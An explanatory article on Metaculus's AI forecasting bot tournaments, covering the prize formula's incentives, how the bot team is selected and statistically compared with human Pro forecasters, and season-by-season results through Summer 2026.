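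Squaring each bot's total score gives bots a strong incentive to take part in the whole season. A bot that joins halfway through and scores as well per question as it would have all season gets half the points. Its squared score is then a quarter as large, so it loses about three quarters of its prize. A dominant bot loses a smaller share, because its own square is a large part of the sum of squares used to divide the pool. If the winner in the last quarter of 2024 had scored half as many points, it would have earned about $3,200, a third of its actual prize.

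Metaculus argues for ranking bots by total score because a high average over a few questions may be luck. In Spring 2026, futuresearch had one of the five highest averages but finished 41st, having forecast only 51 questions. However, totals measure reliability as well as judgement, since a good bot loses points whenever its software fails.

A weak bot can do better by skipping a question, which scores zero, than by making a forecast that is expected to lose points. In the second quarter of 2025, one developer had a bot withhold every yes-or-no forecast above 50% because it had done badly on those the season before. The developer later called this a mistake, because rival bots that answered the questions correctly pulled ahead.

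Avoiding extreme forecasts can also improve a bot's score. Lowering a forecast from 99% to 97% reduces the score by about 2 points if the event happens and raises it by 110 if it doesn't, so the change improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about 1.8% of the time. Language models sometimes misread a question or use old news, and limiting the bot's confidence reduces the points lost to these mistakes. In the Fall 2025 survey, 47% of the top 15 winners set such limits, compared with 29% of the lower half of winners.

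A harder problem is that squaring can reward risk. A total that is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000 averages 2,000, but its square averages 5 million, compared with 4 million for a guaranteed 2,000. The floor at zero also encourages risk, since a bot likely to finish below zero loses nothing by scoring even lower. Nuño Sempere and a co-author described a related problem in contests that pay only the top few. A forecaster can improve their chance of winning by betting on an unlikely outcome, since everyone else will also score well if the likely one occurs. They noted that the problem is worse when there are few questions.

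In its FAQ, Metaculus replies that with enough independent questions its method is "essentially proper". The algebra supports this for strong bots. Suppose a bot estimates an event's chance at 80% while all the others forecast 60%. To maximise its expected squared total, it should exaggerate its disagreement with the field, forecasting about 80.4% if it expects 4,000 points from the other questions and about 84% if it expects 500. These figures ignore the floor at zero and the bot's own effect on the size of the shares. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore greatest for bots with little prize money at stake. Linked questions would strengthen it, since a bot could make the same bet several times, and the weights only partly prevent that.

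A developer who cares more about finishing first than about the money still has a reason to gamble, and no change to the prize formula would remove it.

### A fixed bot in a changing field

A peer score of zero means average accuracy for that season's field, so the level of skill it represents can change from season to season. The closest thing to an unchanging bot for comparing seasons is metac-gpt-4o, which fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its accuracy stayed the same, the other bots must have improved.

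Several things weaken that inference. Metaculus points out that OpenAI made small changes to GPT-4o during this time. The bot's news source changed from Perplexity to AskNews after the first season, and the bot had to start answering numeric and multiple-choice questions in the third season. Some of the fall may also be due to the model's training data getting older.

Ranks are also a poor measure of the distance between bots. Newcomers start with zero points, in the middle of the table, so each one pushes any bot with a negative total down a place. Metaculus ran 42 of the 96 bots in the fourth season, up from 3 of 55 in the first, and many of them used newer models. Relative to the size of the field, metac-gpt-4o recovered a little that season, from the bottom 4% to the bottom 16%. The equivalent bot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a more erratic record, finishing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th.

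Even if the rivals did improve, the fall doesn't show whether better models or better scaffolding was the cause. Wilson and Bash reported that in the first quarter of 2025, twsummerbot averaged 5.51 points per question and metac-gpt-4o averaged −5.53, although both used GPT-4o. They found only weak evidence that the bots had improved, and only on yes-or-no questions.

The model leaderboard is a better guide to progress in the models themselves. It places models on a common scale using head-to-head comparisons, so new entrants don't automatically push an older model down. Metaculus fixed GPT-4o at zero and, in mid-2026, put GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort at about 16 points.

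## How the bot team is tested against the Pro team

The prize ranking compares bots only with one another. To compare them with the best humans, Metaculus calculates head-to-head scores on the questions that both bots and Pros answered. A negative average means the Pros were more accurate. Each season has only about a hundred of these questions but dozens or hundreds of bots, so Metaculus first has to decide which bots to compare.

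### One team and one test

If Metaculus tested every bot against the Pros separately, a few would probably look better through luck alone. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and Metaculus illustrated it with coins in its 2024 method post. A fair coin has about a 3% chance of landing heads five times in a row, so on average about three in 100 fair coins will do so, and it would be wrong to conclude that those three are biased. Similarly, if all 173 bots in Spring 2026 had been exactly as good as the Pros, about four would have looked significantly better.

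In late September 2024, during the first season, two bots had positive average scores against the Pros. By the end of the season, Metaculus found that the Pros' median forecast had beaten all 34 bots that answered more than half of the shared questions, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin.

Metaculus avoids the problem by choosing a single team of bots and testing it once. It picks the team based solely on scores from the bot-only questions, then compares the team with the Pros on the questions they share. A bot can still get onto the team by luck, but the scores that got it there don't count in the comparison. Metaculus published this plan before it knew the first season's results, so it couldn't pick whichever method gave the answer it preferred.

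The two sets of questions aren't fully independent, because they cover the same months and many of the same subjects. For example, a bot that happened to guess the direction of oil prices correctly could earn a place on the team with one question and gain from the same guess on a Pro question. This would favour the bots slightly.

### Choosing the team and combining its forecasts

In 2024, Metaculus chose the bot team by calculating a 95% confidence interval for each bot's average peer score on the bot-only questions and taking the ten bots with the highest lower bounds. (In its method post, Metaculus had planned a slightly different ranking, by t statistic divided by its critical value.) Ranking by the lower bound favours bots that do well consistently over many questions. In the last quarter of 2024, MWG had a higher average than histerio, 8.8 against 7.9, but ranked below it because MWG's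 interval was wider.

Metaculus then tried every team size from one to ten on the same bot-only questions and kept the size whose median forecast had the best baseline score. This is a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 and complete certainty in the right answer gets 100. For the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus chose a team of nine bots this way. It later found an error in the calculation and said that the best team had ten, but that the correction did not materially change the result.

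In the next quarter, the bot team consisted of a single bot, pgodzinai. It scored 29.04 alone and 28.43 when paired with the runner-up, while larger teams scored between 25 and 27. The difference between one bot and two was so small that slightly different questions could easily have produced a different team.

Since the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus has formed the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total spot peer scores on the bot-only questions. It made this change before knowing that quarter's results. The team can differ from the top ten in the prize ranking, which counts all the questions. In Spring 2026, cassi and jonahSingerbot finished in the top ten overall but missed the team, and laertes and nostreambot took their places.

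Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way as the bots':

- For a binary question, it takes the median probability.
- For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If three bots give the options 60/30/10, 50/20/30 and 20/50/30, the medians are 50, 30 and 30, which become about 45%, 27% and 27%.
- For a numeric question, it averages the probability distributions.

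Averaging distributions protects a team from very bad scores, since the combined forecast gives some probability to every value that any member thought likely. Because the logarithm is concave, the team's log score on a numeric question is never worse than the average of its members' log scores. If a bot doesn't forecast on a question, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the others.

### The t-test and the bootstrap

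The two teams now have one head-to-head score for each shared question. Metaculus uses a t-test to judge whether the average is far enough from zero to rule out chance as a reasonable explanation. Because both teams answered the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The steps are:

1. Calculate the weighted average of the scores, using the question weights.
2. Calculate the weighted standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary around that average.
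3. Divide it by the square root of the sum of the weights. This gives the standard error, the amount by which the average would typically vary from one set of questions to another.
4. Divide the average by the standard error to get the t statistic.
5. Look up the critical t value for 95% confidence, with degrees of freedom equal to the sum of the weights minus one.
6. Multiply the critical value by the standard error, then add the result to the average and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

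Using the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions makes the interval wider when questions are linked. In the last quarter of 2024, the Pros' 122 questions counted as 96. Since 2025 every Pro question has had a weight of 1, so the test has been an ordinary t-test. For Spring 2026, the average was −1.25 and the published interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is 3.62 points either side of the average. With a critical value of 1.98, that implies a standard error of about 1.82.

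A t-test assumes that the scores are independent, roughly follow a bell curve and have no extreme outliers. Head-to-head scores are fairly symmetric, but very large wins and losses are more common than under a bell curve (the distribution has "fat tails"). Metaculus therefore checked the method in 2024 with a bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The bootstrap creates many simulated seasons by drawing questions at random from the real set, with replacement. Questions with a higher weight are more likely to be drawn, and the number of draws per season equals the sum of the weights. Metaculus counts a bot as better than the Pros if its total is positive in more than 97.5% of the simulated seasons, and as worse if it is positive in fewer than 2.5%.

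The bootstrap gave narrower intervals than the t-test, although Metaculus had expected it to be more cautious. For mf-bot-3, the t-test gave −14 to 28 and the bootstrap about −8 to 21. That difference is surprisingly large for a bot with more than 30 questions, since both methods should rest on nearly the same standard error. The gap was far larger for SynapseSeer, which had only five weighted questions. The t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap −4 to 10. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method because it was more conservative.

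Fat tails do little harm to the t-test with about a hundred questions, because averages follow a bell curve more closely than single scores do, but they are a bigger problem for small groups of questions. Metaculus gave no confidence intervals for numeric questions in any season from 2025 on, or for multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. In some cases the scores had also failed a Shapiro test, which checks whether data fit a bell curve.

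### The results so far

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest comparison on 1 December. The Pros have had the better average in all six.

| Season | Bots in team | Average score | 95% interval | Questions | Two-sided p | One-sided p | Standard deviation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 (weighted) | 0.036 | 0.018* | 57 |
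| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 (weighted) | 0.079 | 0.04* | 49 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 53 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 | below 0.0001* | 0.00001 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 | 0.49* | 0.247 | 18 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6* | – | 0.935 | 0.47* | – |

Asterisks mark calculations from the published figures, which are not Metaculus's own. Metaculus's list of reports shows no Pro comparison for Fall 2025.

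Metaculus has reported both two-sided and one-sided p-values. A two-sided p-value is the chance of an average at least as far from zero as the one observed, in either direction, if the teams are equally good. A one-sided p-value counts only results in the Pros' favour, so it is half as large when the Pros are ahead. The 2024 reports used two-sided tests, as planned. The headline figures for the first two quarters of 2025 and Spring 2026 were one-sided, and the Summer 2026 figure was two-sided again. Metaculus's May 2026 synthesis lists the first four p-values together without marking which are one-sided.

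The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test only changes the result for the last quarter of 2024. The two-sided p-value for that quarter is 0.079, above the usual 5% threshold, but a one-sided test gives about 0.04, which would have counted as a significant win for the Pros. A one-sided test is a reasonable way to check whether the Pros are ahead, provided Metaculus chooses it in advance. But it can't show that the bots are ahead, which is now a realistic possibility, so the two-sided test is better for future seasons.

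### How much the gap has changed

The first four results show no clear trend. Metaculus noted that the true score could have been −15 throughout, and a calculation from the intervals supports this. Weighting each season by its precision gives an average of −14.9, and if the true score had never changed, differences at least this large would occur about 30% of the time.

The change that followed is much harder to explain by chance. The bot team's score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and Spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the difference. Some of that rise may be a return to the bots' normal level, because the second quarter of 2025 was their worst season. The improvement over the four-season average is a little under 14 points, which is still more than four standard errors.

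The standard deviation of the scores on individual questions also fell, from about 42 points to 18. The two teams usually gave the outcome similar probabilities, so the near-zero average was not just the result of large wins and losses cancelling out. Wilson's p-values for Summer 2026 imply a standard deviation of about 32 if the Pros again had around 100 questions, so the teams may have disagreed more that season even though the average was closer to zero.

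Metaculus rightly warns against calling the Spring 2026 result a tie. The interval runs from a Pro lead of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two. The Pros' lead added up to about 124 points across 99 questions, and in 2024 one side sometimes lost more than that on a single question. Combining Spring and Summer 2026 gives an average Pro lead of about one point, with an interval from a Pro lead of roughly four to a bot lead of roughly two. The data rule out a Pro lead as large as those of 2025 but don't show which team is now better.

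Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take far more questions. If the standard deviation stayed at 18, about 800 questions would give an even chance of a significant result, and about 1,300 would give an 80% chance with a one-sided test. At 100 Pro questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take roughly three to four years, and the bots would have changed by then. With a standard deviation of 32, even a 50% chance of a significant result would require about 2,500 questions.

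### Why the scores changed

Metaculus suggested that the new question types and improvement among the Pros might explain the lower scores in 2025. The averages by question type help test the first explanation.

| Season | Binary | Multiple-choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48 questions) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 (63) | −5.0 (9) | +3.5 (27) |

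The counts for the first quarter of 2025 add up to only 92 of the 96 questions.

Multiple-choice questions can account for most of the drop in the average score in the first quarter of 2025. Without them, the average would have been about −11, close to the 2024 results. They explain less of the second-quarter result, because the bots also did badly on numeric questions that quarter and their binary average was lower than in any earlier season. There were so few questions of each type that some of these differences may be due to chance.

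The other explanation was that the Pros had improved through practice as a team. Metaculus also saw weak evidence that the bots had improved on binary questions, mainly because its GPT-4o bot had fallen far in the rankings despite changing only slightly. A head-to-head score can't directly show whether either team improved because it only measures the difference between them. If both improved by the same amount, the score would stay the same.

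The main cause of the later recovery was most likely better bots. Multiple-choice questions had become less common, but this made little difference, since applying the scores from the second quarter of 2025 to the Spring 2026 mix of questions gives −18.7 instead of −20.0. The Pros also had more practice and three days per question instead of two, which should have widened their lead. By Spring 2026, bot developers had much stronger models. The bot team also probably had a wider range of methods and fewer shared mistakes, because it no longer included any Metac Bots, which all used much the same prompt. They had made up five of the team's ten members in the first quarter of 2025 and three in the second.

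Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap between the scores, since two teams that are both nearly certain and correct score about the same. Metaculus hasn't shown that this happened. A smaller share of the bots' binary questions also resolved No than before, so a habit of predicting No would have worked less well.

### Individual forecasters and larger teams

The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually by total score on the shared questions. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In Spring 2026 nine did, and GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas narrowly beat the tenth. Wilson reports that only four Pros finished above every bot in Summer 2026, when Pros took six of the top ten places.

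The multiple comparisons problem applies again to these rankings, and ranking by total score also penalises bots that miss questions. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 table, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on 71 questions, which was higher than the averages of six of the ten Pros, but it ranked 15th. Its interval ran from 11 to 35, so its high average could easily have been luck.

Combining forecasts may help the bots more than the Pros, which would explain how most Pros could beat every bot while the two teams scored almost the same. The Pros have already read each other's forecasts, so taking their median adds less new information. In Spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. How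 close the bots appear to the Pros therefore depends on which bots Metaculus selects.

The Pro team also did better on 64% of the Spring 2026 questions. If each side had an even chance on every question, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win most questions and still be less accurate on average. Suppose events have a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The overconfident forecaster wins nine times out of ten but averages about two points less, because the one loss is much larger than the wins. Metaculus found a similar pattern in Spring 2026, when many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros'.

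### What the Pros did better in 2024

The two 2024 reports also covered calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the average forecast on questions that resolve Yes minus the average forecast on questions that resolve No.

In the third quarter, the bot team was poorly calibrated, because events it put at about 29% happened only 12% of the time. It also had weaker discrimination than the Pros. Its average forecast was 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 36 points for the Pros. A statistical adjustment could have corrected much of the poor calibration, but not the weaker discrimination, which came from having less information about the events.

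By the last quarter, pgodzinai was about as well calibrated as the Pros, but it scored 26 points on discrimination and they scored 44. Metaculus concluded that discrimination explained the Pros' better accuracy. It also pointed out that pgodzinai's five worst questions all resolved Yes after the bot had given them chances of 12% to 23%, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if those forecasts were right. That figure is misleading because Metaculus picked the five worst results after the fact from more than a hundred questions. Even a perfect forecaster will have some unlikely outcomes in a set that large.

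### The comparison with the Quarterly Cup crowd

In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus also compared bots with the general public on 27 questions from the Quarterly Cup. It used questions outside the Cup to choose a separate bot team, and combined the human entrants' latest forecasts without giving recent ones extra weight. According to Metaculus, the crowd beat the bots by 4.8 points. Metaculus gave no confidence interval because the scores failed the Shapiro test for normality. If they varied as much as those in that season's Pro comparison, the standard error would be about 10 points, roughly twice the crowd's lead. The Pros led the bots by 17.7 points that season, but on different questions, so the two leads don't show how much better the Pros were than the crowd.

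Two Metac Bots also entered the Cup directly. metac-o1 came 25th of 617, and metac-gpt-4o came 547th. One of the Cup's questions was about how high the better of the two would place, and metac-o1 predicted its own success much better than the human crowd did. The points it won on that question moved it up from 34th place.
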